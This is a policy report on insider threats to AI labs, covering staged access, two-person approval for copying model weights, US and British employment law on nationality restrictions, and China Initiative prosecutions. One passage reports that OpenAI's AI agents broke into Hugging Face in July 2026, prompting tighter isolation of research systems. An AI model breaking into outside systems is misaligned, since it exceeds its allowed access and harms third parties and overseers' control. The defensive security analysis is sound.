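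Provisional access gives a new employee few permissions at first and adds more over time. It limits thefts like Chenguang Gong's, which began soon after he joined his employer. Thiergart and colleagues would require extra safeguards for anyone who gets access before their vetting is complete. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes a system in which permission to use sensitive resources expires after a set period unless someone renews it, so people who change projects do not keep their old access indefinitely.

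### What the labs say they do

OpenAI restricts access to its projects through a practice it calls "tenting". According to Wilkins's *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*, which summarizes a Financial Times report, the company cut the number of staff with access to sensitive work and restricted where they could discuss it. In November 2026, Constantin, summarizing a later Financial Times report, described "tented spaces" and turnstiles in OpenAI's offices, with private and public meeting rooms in separate areas.

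Meta's Superintelligence Lab occupies a building in Menlo Park that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. The later newspaper report relies on people familiar with each company's plans. Neither account gives the number of people with access to each restricted area, which matters more than the physical barriers.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company protects its model weights. An employee who needs access must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request, and the permission later expires automatically. The company had also introduced "preliminary" limits on outbound data, which it hoped to tighten until stealing the weights unnoticed became very difficult. To introduce these limits, it had to work out how data was leaving its systems,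 which made suspicious transfers easier to detect.

In the same document, Anthropic did not claim protection against employees who can access systems that process weights, even temporarily, or against insiders working for a foreign state. These are the insiders who worry labs most, though two-person approval might still stop some of them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), which sets these commitments, reached version 3.3 in May 2026, so the 2025 account may no longer match what the company does.

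OpenAI's 2024 post described a rule that several people must approve any access to the storage holding unreleased weights. It also described blocking outbound connections to destinations not on an approved list. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* repeats the approval rule and adds a limit on how fast authorized staff can use the interface to an unreleased model.

RAND arranged its recommendations in five security levels, and the SL5 draft aims for the highest. Level 2 should stop most opportunistic professional hackers, and level 3 is the first meant to stop insiders. The table shows the level at which each measure first appears.

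| Measure | RAND level | Draft SL5 standard | Published by the labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneditable access log | 2 | Escorts log everything visitors do | OpenAI and Anthropic keep logs |
| Copy-resistant interface | 3 | Only tested, signed code runs beside the weights | OpenAI restricts who uses its interface, and how fast |
| Approval by more than one person | 3 | Two people, including a weight custodian | OpenAI and Anthropic require it |
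| Hardware cap on outbound data | 4 | Required | Anthropic had preliminary limits in 2025 |
| Supervision of everyone near the weights | 5 | Custodians work in pairs and escort everyone else | Neither company describes it |

RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach level 5. Both companies' published measures are closest to level 3, but it is hard to tell from company statements how consistently staff apply them.

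### When two approvers are as weak as one

Suppose one in every 1,000 staff is a malicious insider and a lab picks two people at random to approve copying the weights. If one person being malicious doesn't change the odds that the other is, the chance that both are malicious is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million.

That figure holds only if approvers are chosen at random. The imaginary lab with 2,000 staff and two insiders has almost two million possible pairs, only one of which is made up of both insiders. If the insiders could choose each other as approvers, the second approval would not stop them.

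The next table, which uses invented assumptions, keeps the rate at one insider per 1,000 staff but varies how the second person is chosen or behaves. The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen employee is an insider and would get approval for a theft.

| Second approver | Chance of approving a theft | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| Picked at random, reads every request | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
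| Insider picks from 20 colleagues and knows if one is an insider | 1 in 50 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Insider has a 5% chance of having recruited the approver | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Honest, but approves one request in ten unread | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Honest, but approves nine requests in ten unread | 9 in 10 | 1 in 1,100 |

The independence assumption does not hold for recruitment because a government that has recruited one employee has good reason to look for another in the same company, as prosecutors say a Saudi official did at Twitter. The second recruit may not realize what is happening, since RAND points out that recruiters can hide whom they work for and invent a cause that appeals to the employee, such as making the company more open or slowing down AI.

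Friendship has a similar effect, even when no one has been recruited. People who do favours such as scanning an absent colleague's badge, as someone did for Ding, may also approve a request without asking why.

Routine approval does the most damage in the table, and it requires no dishonesty. An approver who receives forty requests a week, all for ordinary debugging, will soon stop reading them. The best remedy is probably to reduce the number of requests by letting staff do most of their work through the copy-resistant interface. A lab can also choose approvers from another team and rotate them, which the guidance in the SL5 draft suggests as a way to make collusion harder. RAND's level 4 includes occasional tests of employees' integrity, and a lab could adapt these by sending approvers a request they should refuse.

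Limiting access to a very small group makes it harder to find an independent approver. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to perhaps the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. A group of 20 is less likely to contain an insider threat than a group of 500, but its members will know each other well and may trust each other too easily. An approver from outside the group, such as a member of the security team, would help.

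### The researcher's first year

Say the researcher from Beijing joins a team in California that trains models to write better code. The lab might use the following timetable for everyone who takes the job.

| Stage | What she can do | What the lab needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Day one | Read her team's code and results, train small models, question the team's current model through the interface | Identity confirmed in person, outside income ended |
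| Three months | Run large experiments on the team's model, still through the interface | Remaining record checks finished, a manager's statement that the work requires it |
| One year | Join a second project and learn how the lab trains its next model | No unexplained activity in the logs, conflicts such as shares in a competitor resolved |
| When a job requires it | Work on systems that hold the weights, with a second person's approval each time | A fresh review for the new job, any export licence |

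No one at the lab is ever allowed to copy the weights alone, including a researcher whose history cannot be verified. She would get access on the same timetable as a recruit from Stanford, so the gaps in her history do not single her out. If the lab wanted a longer first stage only for her, it would have to consider employment law.

The new researcher can do useful work on her first day. She could still steal her team's code, which is valuable, but not the model or another team's methods. She may have to stay off some of this work until she sells her shares in her old company.

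A lab would have reason to trust her more if a colleague from her last two years in Beijing moved abroad and confirmed what her team did, or if the company published the work. But a lab that waits for proof that she has no secret agreement with an official will never widen her access.

A clean record is weaker evidence than it may seem. If monitoring would expose half of all existing insiders within a year, a clean first year would roughly halve the odds that she is one. But a patient insider could behave perfectly for that year, and an honest employee could turn later, as Ding seems to have done. A good record is therefore a reason to share more ideas with her, but not to drop the second approver. The lab should also be able to narrow her access again. Thiergart and colleagues propose suspending it when warning signs appear.

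### Ideas, delays and administrators

Limits on outbound data do very little to protect ideas. A model's architecture, the structure engineers choose before training begins, is compact enough to leave "in the mind of an engineer", as RAND puts it. Many more people also need to know the architecture than need the weights. Even at one megabit per second, a 100-kilobyte description of a training method would transfer in under a second.

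Researchers also take ideas with them legally when they change jobs. Wilkins reports that Meta offered some OpenAI developers signing bonuses as high as nine figures. A project wall reduces how much each departing researcher knows, but she still takes what she learned on her own projects, even though a confidentiality agreement may let the company sue her.

Limiting access within a lab also slows research. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI responded by isolating more of its research systems and reducing permanent permissions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a significant number of research tasks were still on hold that August. Those changes were meant to contain AI agents, so they don't show how much separating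 employees would slow research, but a lab would also use isolation and fewer permanent permissions against a human insider. Separating teams probably causes further delays, since a researcher who cannot see another team's failed experiment may repeat it.

Safety research could suffer too. People who study a model's inner workings often need direct access to its weights. The SL5 draft would allow this only with code that had already passed testing, and it would ban interactive coding on systems with that access. Researchers who are used to trying an idea, looking at the result and changing a line would have to work much more slowly.

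Researchers under pressure will ask for exceptions. OpenAI said in a 2024 post that exceptions are vital in some cases, as long as other safeguards compensate for them, and Anthropic said in 2025 that it was still reducing exceptions and bypasses to its controls. A lab that grants exceptions mainly to senior staff may have its weakest controls on the people who know the most.

An administrator who can change the approval system, the logs and the network limits has more power than any researcher they restrict. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, a co-author of the RAND report, recommends interfaces that no insider can override alone. It adds that staff who could undermine security by themselves may need special protection. A lab can divide the work so that the person who maintains the logs cannot approve access, but small security teams may struggle to do this.

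Labs rent computers from cloud providers, so some administrators work for those providers. A critical forum post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argues that Anthropic's promise to withstand corporate espionage teams must include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic says its partners must have equivalent controls, including protection against their own insiders, but a lab would find that hard to check for each employee.

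Better hardware could reduce this dependence on administrators. Confidential computing protects data while the chip is using it, so even someone who controls the machine should be unable to read it. RAND judged in 2024 that the technology was promising but not ready for production. In expert rankings published by Gekker and colleagues, it came fourth in importance among AI security priorities, and a tamper-proof module for storing weights came eighth. Until such hardware is ready, the lab should probably give administrators its most thorough checks, wherever they were born.

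### Walls around a job and walls around a nationality

A lab could instead keep its current access rules but bar people from one country. Suppose 100 people in the lab with 2,000 staff can copy the weights, and 25 of them come from country X. At the rates assumed earlier, one in 500 people from X is an insider, versus one in 1,500 of everyone else. The table compares a ban on people from X to a smaller group of custodians with the same mix of origins.

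| Who can copy the weights | People | Expected number of insiders |
|---|---|---|
| The current group | 100 | 0.10 |
| The current group without people from X | 75 | 0.05 |
| Custodians of any origin | 20 | 0.02 |
| Custodians without people from X | 15 | 0.01 |

Even if people from X are three times as likely to be insiders, reducing the group to 20 lowers the risk more than the ban does. It also shrinks the benefit of adding a ban, from 0.05 expected insiders to 0.01. Two-person approval would lower the risk further in every row. Someone who thinks a single theft would be catastrophic might still want the ban for that 0.01 reduction, but it would exclude a quarter of the custodians because of where they come from.

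Restricting who can copy weights and restricting access by nationality also affect careers differently. The 80 people who can no longer copy weights can keep working through the interface, alongside colleagues who face the same limits. A nationality restriction bars 25 people from work that the rest of their team does every day. They would find it hard to lead a project they cannot see and would have little reason to stay, and any who left for a competitor would take their knowledge with them.

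Rules based on nationality can also miss insiders such as Gong and Peter Williams, whereas limits based on the job would have applied to both. Job-based limits also help contain AI systems that misbehave, since Thiergart and colleagues expect defences against those systems to overlap substantially with defences against foreign states.

If export law requires a lab to keep Chinese nationals out of a weapons-related test, the lab can limit the restriction to that test.

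Managers can also turn a restriction based on job into one based on nationality through the people they pick for the job. If 25 of the 100 people eligible to become custodians came from country X and none of the 20 chosen did, the lab would need a good explanation, because a random draw would produce that result only about once in 700 times.

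## What employment law lets a lab ask and decide

A lab that never picks anyone from country X as a custodian of its model weights may have to explain the pattern in court. US law has separate rules for citizenship and national origin, so the outcome there would depend partly on which of the two the lab's managers used to sort people. National origin is the country a person or her ancestors came from, so a researcher born in Beijing still has a Chinese national origin after she becomes a US citizen. In Britain, a single statute covers both citizenship and national origin.

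### Who is protected in the United States

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers with 15 or more staff from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, but it does not mention citizenship. In 1969 Farah Manufacturing refused to hire Cecilia Espinoza, a Mexican citizen living lawfully in Texas, as a seamstress because it did not employ non-citizens. The Supreme Court ruled in *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing Co* (1973) that this was not national-origin discrimination. Farah was not excluding people of Mexican descent, who made up 97% of the seamstresses at its San Antonio division, according to Quimbee's *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing Co*.

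The ruling does not protect every citizenship rule. The Supreme Court added that an employer would break the law if it hired non-citizens of Anglo-Saxon background but refused those of Mexican ancestry. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, also considers a citizenship rule unlawful if its purpose or effect is to discriminate by national origin (EEOC informal staff letter, 2004).

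Congress partly closed the gap in 1986 by amending the Immigration and Nationality Act (INA), as Bloomberg Government's *Little-Known Part of Immigration and Nationality Act Packs a Punch* (2022) recounts. Employers with more than three employees may not hire, recruit or fire on the basis of citizenship status. The U.S. Code's *Unfair immigration-related employment practices* limits this protection to citizens and other US nationals, refugees, people granted asylum, and most permanent residents. Permanent residents lose it if they do not apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible, usually after five years of permanent residence.

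People on temporary work visas do not have this protection. Employers may prefer candidates who don't need sponsorship, according to Justice Department slides published by Upwardly Global (2025), a charity that helps immigrants find work. Under the INA, a lab could therefore reject the researcher from Beijing because she needs an H-1B visa. It could not reject a recent green-card holder for not being a citizen, except to choose an equally qualified citizen or where a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires citizenship.

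Section 1981, a civil-rights statute dating from 1866, gives everyone in the country the same right to make contracts as white citizens. Courts apply it to employment and treat ancestry as part of race, so a Chinese American engineer can sue under it without first complaining to an agency, and there is no cap on damages. The appeals court that covers New York has ruled that it also stops private employers from discriminating against non-citizens, but the one that covers Texas has ruled that it does not. In 2024 the appeals court that covers California ruled in *Rajaram v. Meta Platforms* that it protects US citizens when employers favor visa holders over them.

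California's Fair Employment and Housing Act applies to employers with five or more staff. State regulations under the Act also restrict discrimination based on immigration status unless federal immigration law requires it. These regulations may help visa holders whom the INA does not cover.

| Rule | What it bars | Who can use it | Security exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| INA | Citizenship-status discrimination in hiring, recruitment and firing | Citizens, refugees, asylees, most green-card holders | A law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it |
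| Title VII | Discrimination by national origin or race in any employment decision | All applicants and staff | A federal security programme imposes the requirement |
| Section 1981 | Discrimination by race or ancestry; citizenship is disputed | All applicants and staff | None in the text |
| California law | Discrimination by national origin, ancestry, race or immigration status | All applicants and staff | Federal or state security regulations |

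Title VII's security exception protects an employer that rejects someone for failing a requirement imposed under a federal statute or executive order in the interest of national security, according to EEOC guidance (2016). It does not cover requirements that come only from a lab's own security policy.

If an intelligence agency in one of the partnerships that NSPM-11 offers advised against giving a researcher access, a lab might argue that she had failed a federal security requirement. But NSPM-11 is a presidential memorandum, not an executive order, and the partnerships are voluntary, so a court could easily decide that the lab had made the decision itself.

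### Export rules are not a reason to hire only citizens

The Justice Department's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) explains that the export regulations contain no hiring requirements. Green-card holders, refugees and asylees can see controlled technology without a licence, just as citizens can, though employers often assume that any job involving it requires a US citizen. A lab may check a person's status to find out whether it needs a licence, but should do so only for jobs that involve controlled technology.

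The lab should also keep this check separate from Form I-9, which every US employer uses to confirm that a new employee may work. The employee chooses which documents to show for the I-9, and demanding proof of a particular immigration status can break the law. General Motors combined the two checks between July 2019 and May 2021, so new non-citizen staff had to produce documents they did not need for the I-9. It also made green-card holders show a foreign passport as a condition of employment. The company paid $365,000 in civil penalties and agreed to separate the checks, according to the Justice Department.

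In a more ambitious case, the Justice Department alleged in August 2023 that from 2018 to 2022 SpaceX had discouraged refugees and asylees from applying and refused to hire them, wrongly claiming that export law allowed it to employ only citizens and green-card holders. The jobs included cooks and dishwashers as well as rocket engineers.

The government's case against SpaceX ended without a ruling on whether the company had discriminated. SpaceX sued in Texas, arguing that the administrative judges who hear such cases hold office unconstitutionally, and in November 2023 a federal judge put the government's case on hold. The government dropped it in February 2025 "with prejudice", meaning that it cannot bring the same case again. SpaceX had not yet filed an answer, according to the *Order Confirming Dismissal* (2025) from OCAHO, the office where those judges sit. The Texas court then dismissed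 SpaceX's own suit as moot, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOJ drops case against SpaceX for discriminatory hiring practices against immigrants*. Other employers can therefore still raise the same challenge to the judges.

### Enforcement since 2025

The Justice Department has since concentrated on employers that favour foreign workers. In 2025 it relaunched its Protecting U.S. Workers Initiative. According to the department, the relaunched initiative began with a $71,916 penalty for Epik Solutions, a Californian recruiting company that had preferred H-1B holders.

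The thirteenth settlement, in August 2026, was with OpenAI and a subsidiary. It concerned PERM, the labour-certification process under which an employer can sponsor someone for a green card only if it has looked in good faith for a qualified US worker and found none. The Justice Department's *Civil Rights Division Secures Settlement with OpenAI for Discriminating Against U.S. Workers* reports that OpenAI left PERM jobs off its careers website, made people apply on paper by post, and advertised on the radio late at night. The case involved fewer than ten positions. OpenAI agreed to pay $1.2 million in penalties and set up a $2 million fund for people who lost out.

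This matters for security because a green card removes the need for an export licence, which gives labs a reason to sponsor foreign researchers quickly. They can still do so, but a sham search for American candidates could now cost them a lot of money. Some leading researchers can avoid PERM by qualifying for a green card through their own achievements.

Other agencies have moved in the same direction. In September 2025 the Labor Department announced Project Firewall, a programme to investigate abuse of H-1B visas, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The EEOC, DOJ, and DOL Amplify National Origin Discrimination*. In November the EEOC (2025) published new material on bias against American workers. Its chair had already made fighting such bias a priority.

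The change is in emphasis. Facebook settled a case over similar PERM practices for about $14 million in 2021, and the Biden administration also penalized companies for excluding non-citizens. A lab that turned away green-card holders today might face less risk of a federal suit than in 2023. But the statute has not changed, and a rejected candidate can file a charge within 180 days and take the case to a judge if the government does not.

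### Reports from outside investigators

The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act applies whenever an employer pays an outside agency for a report on someone's character, reputation or history, even if the report doesn't cover credit. Before ordering the report, the lab must tell the candidate about it in a separate document and get her written permission. Before rejecting her because of anything in the report, the lab must give her a copy and a summary of her rights. She can then dispute a mistake with the agency, which normally has 30 days to investigate.

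California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) also lets a candidate tick a box to receive a copy of the report even if the lab hires her, and the lab then has three business days to send it. An employer that breaks the Act's rules can owe her $10,000 even if she suffered no loss. Another California law generally bars a lab from asking about convictions until it has made a conditional offer, so a request for a Chinese police certificate should wait until then.

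In *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026), Tom Lyons argued that ICRAA in effect prevents companies from checking their staff for foreign influence. Lyons is a former CIA officer whose organization, the 2430 Group, helps companies resist economic espionage. He said candidates should not see counterintelligence assessments of themselves. He asked Congress to override the state law and give technology companies federal authority to make these checks.

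His concern is reasonable in some cases. If an assessment records that a researcher's former manager also works with Chinese intelligence, giving the researcher a copy could warn them if they are an agent and endanger whoever supplied the information. But "prevents" is too strong, because both laws have exceptions for investigations of suspected misconduct. A lab that finds unexplained downloads can therefore hire an investigator without warning the employee. Agencies can also generally withhold the names of people they interviewed.

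A lab can avoid most of these duties by having its own staff do the research, although it must usually give candidates copies of any public records, such as court judgments, that it collects about them. This option suits a start-up less well than OpenAI and Anthropic, which have hired dozens of counterintelligence staff. The research also may not stay secret, because since 2023 California's privacy law has let applicants and staff ask larger companies for the personal data those companies hold about them.

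Just Security suggests a narrower override, limited to the procedural requirements of ICRAA and similar state laws and to defined sensitive AI jobs. But overriding state law alone would not achieve what Lyons wants, because the federal act would still entitle a candidate to a copy of an outside report before the lab rejected her because of it. The act's national-security exception applies only to government agencies.

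The best argument for keeping the right to a copy of the report is that most flags are false. In the imaginary lab with two insiders, the check flagged about 62 honest people for every insider. A researcher is often the only person who can spot that an investigator has confused her with someone of the same name. If she can't see the report, the lab may lose a good candidate without ever learning why.

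A compromise would be to show candidates the facts and let them respond, while withholding sources and analysis. For example, the lab could ask the researcher from Beijing whether she held a post at a named institute without explaining how it found the claim. If Congress allowed secret assessments, it could also require an independent review of any rejection based on one.

Lyons also wants Congress to make it a crime to accept money from designated foreign talent programmes, partly to give companies grounds to dismiss staff who do. Labs in California probably don't need a new law to dismiss them. Most American employees are employed at will, so a lab can already fire someone for hiding outside income, provided it applies the same rule whichever country the money comes from.

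### Nationality under British law

Britain's Equality Act 2010 defines race to include nationality as well as colour and ethnic or national origins. Farah's policy would therefore have been direct race discrimination in London. An employer generally cannot justify direct race discrimination with a good business reason, and compensation is not capped.

A rule that applies to everyone is indirectly discriminatory if it puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can justify it as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The UK Supreme Court decided in *Taiwo v Olaigbe* (2016) that immigration status is not the same as nationality, so a lab that declines to sponsor visas is probably not discriminating directly. It might still have to justify the policy's effect on foreign applicants.

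Section 192 of the Act permits anything done to safeguard national security, as long as it is proportionate. Unlike the exception in Title VII, it does not require a government order, and its wording covers any "person", which should include a company. But a lab would have to show that it was protecting the country and not just its own trade secrets. Measures to prevent the theft of weights that a hostile government could use for cyberattacks might qualify, but measures to protect a method for making a chatbot cheaper probably would not.

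The Act also allows an employer to discriminate by nationality under arrangements that a minister has approved. A lab that believes it needs a nationality rule would be much safer asking for that approval than relying on its own view of national security.

### Four policies compared

The table gives the likely position of a private lab with no government order or contract that requires different treatment.

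| Policy | California | London |
|---|---|---|
| The same questions for everyone | Lawful if they relate to the job | Lawful if the lab can justify any unequal effect |
| Extra questions only for people born in China | Almost certainly unlawful | Unlawful unless section 192 applies |
| No Chinese nationals in weight-access roles | Probably unlawful, but not settled | Unlawful unless section 192 applies |
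| No access until an export licence arrives | Lawful where the rules require a licence | Unsettled |

The EEOC's *Pre-Employment Inquiries and Security/Background Checks for Certain Religious or Ethnic Groups* confirms that an employer may put members of an ethnic group through the same checks as everyone else. The risk comes from how the lab uses the answers. If it rejected everyone with parents in a listed country, nearly all of those rejected might be from that country, and the lab would have to prove that the rule was job related and necessary. A question about undisclosed foreign payments would be easier to defend. An April 2025 executive order told US agencies to give low priority to cases based only on unequal effects, but private plaintiffs can still bring them.

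Asking extra questions only of people born in China is the clearest violation. Birthplace counts as national origin, and the EEOC rules out heightened security checks for particular ethnic groups. A lab could instead ask the extra questions of anyone who has recently lived or worked in a listed country, as the British baseline standard does for time abroad. This would still affect foreign-born staff most, so the lab should be able to explain why it needs each answer.

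A ban on Chinese nationals in jobs with access to weights raises harder legal questions. The lab would cite *Espinoza* and argue that it was excluding people by citizenship. But the employer in that case refused all non-citizens, whereas this lab would accept Indians and Canadians, so its policy looks much more like choosing by national origin. EEOC guidance also forbids employers to keep people out of particular positions or physically isolate them because of where they come from. That guidance was still in force in late 2025, according to Proskauer's *EEOC Issues Updated Guidance on National Origin Discrimination*.

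The INA would help a Chinese green-card holder whom the lab refused to hire for such a job. It is less clear that it would help a current employee with the same status who was denied a transfer, because the ban covers hiring and firing but does not mention assignments. However, the remedies a judge can order include lifting restrictions on an employee's assignments.

A lab might find it easier under federal law to defend a ban on all temporary visa holders than a ban on only Chinese visa holders, even though the broader ban would exclude more people. California's rules on immigration status might still forbid the broader ban.

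In London the ban would depend on section 192, and the lab would struggle to show that it was proportionate. In the earlier example, cutting the number of people who could copy the weights from 100 to 20 reduced the risk more than barring everyone from country X. A tribunal would probably ask why the lab had not cut access first.

Withholding access until a licence arrives is different because US export law requires it. The same would be true of a direct government order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026. The lab should withhold only the controlled work, and only from people who need a licence, so a green-card holder should not have to wait. According to a law firm's commentary on JD Supra, *Don't Let the Government Name, Shame*, the Justice Department expects employers to allow reasonable time to get a licence for someone they can keep away from the technology in the meantime.

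It is unclear what a lab may do when the government will never grant the licence, as with Chinese nationals and arms data. The INA would not stop the lab from rejecting a visa holder for a job that consists entirely of work with arms data. She could still sue under Title VII, and the lab would reply that it rejected her because of the licensing policy, not her national origin. That defence would be much weaker if only a small part of the job involved arms data and a colleague could do that part.

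A London lab could face conflicting duties under American export rules and British equality law. Britain has no general deemed-export rule, but showing US-controlled technology to a Chinese colleague in London can count as a re-export that needs an American licence. The Equality Act has an exception for acts required by British legislation, but not for acts required by foreign law. A short delay in the colleague's access to the controlled files alone might be proportionate under section 192, though the lab would have to argue that obeying an American rule protects British national security.

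## What the China Initiative prosecuted and what it did to scientists

A lab that reviews its employees' foreign ties is doing privately what the US Justice Department tried to do with criminal charges. From November 2018 to February 2022, the department ran the China Initiative, a programme to find and prosecute people who stole American technology for China. Many of those it charged were university scientists, and prosecutors often accused them only of leaving a Chinese job or grant off a form.

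### From stolen secrets to missing disclosures

The Department of Justice (2021) justified the programme partly with its own caseload, saying on a web page that about 80% of its economic-espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and that about 60% of trade-secret cases had at least some link to China. The first figure is less striking because economic espionage by definition involves a foreign government. *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (2021), a study for the Committee of 100, an association of prominent Chinese Americans, counted defendants from 1996 to 2020. The share accused of stealing secrets to benefit China was still very large for one country, at just under half according to MIT Technology Review.

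Theft is hard to prove because prosecutors must show that the information was secret and that the defendant took it. A disclosure case needs little more than a form and a foreign contract left off it. *Judge Acquits Nanotechnologist as Pressure Mounts on DOJ China Initiative* (Thomas, 2021) explains that the Justice Department saw concealing such ties as part of a systematic Chinese effort to exploit American research, even where nobody had stolen anything.

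Prosecutors also faced pressure to produce cases. In 2020 John Demers, who ran the department's national security division, said he wanted all 94 US attorneys' districts to bring cases, according to an open letter quoted in CSET's *Professor acquittal is China Initiative out of control*. Maggie Lewis, a law professor at Seton Hall University, argued in the same article that once a department names an initiative, its officers feel pressure to find cases that fit, whether or not anyone intends it.

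### Counting the cases

The Justice Department never defined what made something a China Initiative case, so reporters at MIT Technology Review had to build their own list. They started with the press releases on the department's web page and looked up the court files for each case. They then added cases that officials had acknowledged elsewhere but left off the page. They said in The China Project's *Inside the DOJ's China Initiative with the MIT Technology Review* (2021) that the press releases sometimes did not match the court files very well.

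By December 2021 their database held 77 cases and 148 individual defendants, of whom 130, or 88%, were of Chinese heritage. Only 19 of the cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, which covers ordinary trade-secret theft as well as theft for a foreign government. Another 23 concerned "research integrity", mostly undisclosed ties. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted, but many of the others were still awaiting trial or out of reach abroad.

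Other counts differ considerably. CSET's autumn 2021 article gives 28 prosecutions and eight convictions or guilty pleas. Prosecutors had won convictions against four of a dozen professors of Chinese origin or descent, none for espionage or theft.

The heritage figure does not by itself prove racial profiling. China's talent programmes recruit heavily among Chinese scientists abroad, so even a scrupulous investigation of those programmes would produce mostly Chinese defendants. Jenny Lee, a higher-education researcher, called the figure indisputable evidence of racial profiling, according to Scientific American's *The Controversial China Initiative Is Ending, and Researchers Are Relieved*.

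Conviction rates are better evidence. If prosecutors demand equally strong proof before charging anyone, juries should convict different groups at similar rates. According to MIT Technology Review, the Committee of 100 study found that prosecutors charged people of Chinese heritage with these crimes more often than other people, but were significantly less successful at convicting them. That would be expected if prosecutors had lowered their threshold for charging people of Chinese heritage, though cases can also be weaker for other reasons, such as witnesses or documents stuck in China.

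### Three professors

In January 2021, federal agents arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a naturalized US citizen. Prosecutors accused him of hiding positions in China when he applied for a Department of Energy grant in 2017. They also said he and his research group had received at least $29 million from abroad, including $19 million from a Chinese university, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ drops China Initiative case against MIT professor*.

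MIT had supported the partnership with the Shenzhen university. Some of the posts were unpaid or came through Chen's work for MIT. A year after the arrest, an Energy Department official told prosecutors that Chen had not been required to disclose the posts and that the agency would probably have funded him anyway, according to Fox Business' *US dismisses criminal charges against MIT professor accused of hiding China ties*. Prosecutors, who could have checked the agency's requirements before charging Chen, then dropped the case.

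Anming Hu, a Chinese-born Canadian, studied nanotechnology at the University of Tennessee. In 2018 the FBI suspected him of economic espionage and of secretly belonging to Thousand Talents, a Chinese talent programme. The lead agent admitted in court that he had used Google Translate to read the Chinese articles that prompted the investigation. The agent had also pressed Hu to attend a conference in Beijing and report back, but Hu refused. According to Hu's lawyer, agents then followed him for a year and a half.

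The agents found no espionage, but they learned that Hu had a part-time job at Beijing University of Technology. Congress bars NASA from spending money on collaboration with China, so prosecutors charged Hu with defrauding the agency by hiding the job. The job contracts were genuine and, as Thomas reports, paid about $4,700 a month for at least two months a year, or a minimum of about $9,400. Tennessee's disclosure form gave payments above $10,000 as an example of what to report.

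NASA's rules were no clearer, and some documents suggested that the China restriction did not apply to university staff. Hu had also told contacts at a NASA laboratory about his Chinese collaborations, and those contacts and university officials had deleted the references from his application. A jury deadlocked in June 2021, and Judge Thomas Varlan acquitted him in September. By then he had lost his job because he could not renew his work permit after the arrest. The university later put him back on its payroll, according to Chemistry World.

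Feng "Franklin" Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, is a harder case because he did hide something. A visiting scholar angry about an authorship dispute demanded $300,000 from him and threatened to report him as a spy. When he ignored her, she sent the FBI an anonymous tip, then impersonated other people to make further accusations. Appeals judge Moritz (2024) recounts in *United States of America v. Feng Tao* that the FBI found no evidence of espionage, but did find that Tao had won a Chinese state award and was negotiating a full-time professorship at Fuzhou University.

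Tao had asked a Kansas colleague about splitting his time with another university but said the other university was in Germany. He recruited students for a laboratory in Fuzhou, and in September 2018 he left the disclosure section of his annual form blank. Prosecutors never directly proved that he had signed the Fuzhou contract.

Prosecutors charged Tao with ten crimes but dropped two, and the jury acquitted him of four. The trial judge then threw out three of the four convictions because the government had not shown a scheme to take anyone's money or property. In July 2024 the appeals court overturned the last conviction, for a false statement. Such a statement is a crime only if it could influence a federal decision, and neither of Tao's funders had an application from him pending when he submitted the form. One judge dissented. The majority assumed for the sake of argument that the statement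 was false, so it did not decide whether Tao had been honest with his employer.

### Convictions that stood

Yanjun Xu was an officer of China's Ministry of State Security. According to the Department of Justice's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*, he used false names and front organizations to invite aviation engineers to give talks at Chinese universities. He and others paid for the engineers' travel and gave them a stipend. While the engineers were at dinner, his colleagues hacked or copied the computers they had left in their hotel rooms.

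In 2017 an engineer at GE Aviation in Cincinnati accepted one of these invitations. The FBI took over the engineer's correspondence with Xu, who asked for design information and a list of the files on the engineer's work computer. Belgian police arrested Xu in April 2018, when he came to meet the engineer with cash. He received 20 years in prison, and an appeals court upheld the sentence (Gina Kim, 2024, *6th Circ. Backs 20 Years For Chinese Spy Who Targeted GE*). In November 2024 President Biden released him in a prisoner swap, along with his recruit Ji Chaoqun, the spy who had joined the US Army Reserve (Rumpf-Whitten and Heinrich, 2024, *US swaps prisoners with China, releasing 3 convicted spies*).

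Xiaoqing Zheng designed turbine seals at GE Power, where he had worked since 2008. Between about 2016 and 2018, he started two businesses in China to develop similar seals and secretly sent GE's designs to himself and a partner there, according to the appeal ruling published by FindLaw. A jury convicted him of conspiracy to commit economic espionage but not of 11 other counts. He was sentenced to two years in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Former GE Power Engineer Sentenced for Conspiracy to Commit Economic Espionage*. Zheng was a Thousand Talents member, so such ties can accompany real theft.

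The department's two strongest cases did not depend on the China Initiative, because both arrests came before it began. Xu was arrested seven months earlier, and the FBI arrested Zheng in August 2018, three months earlier.

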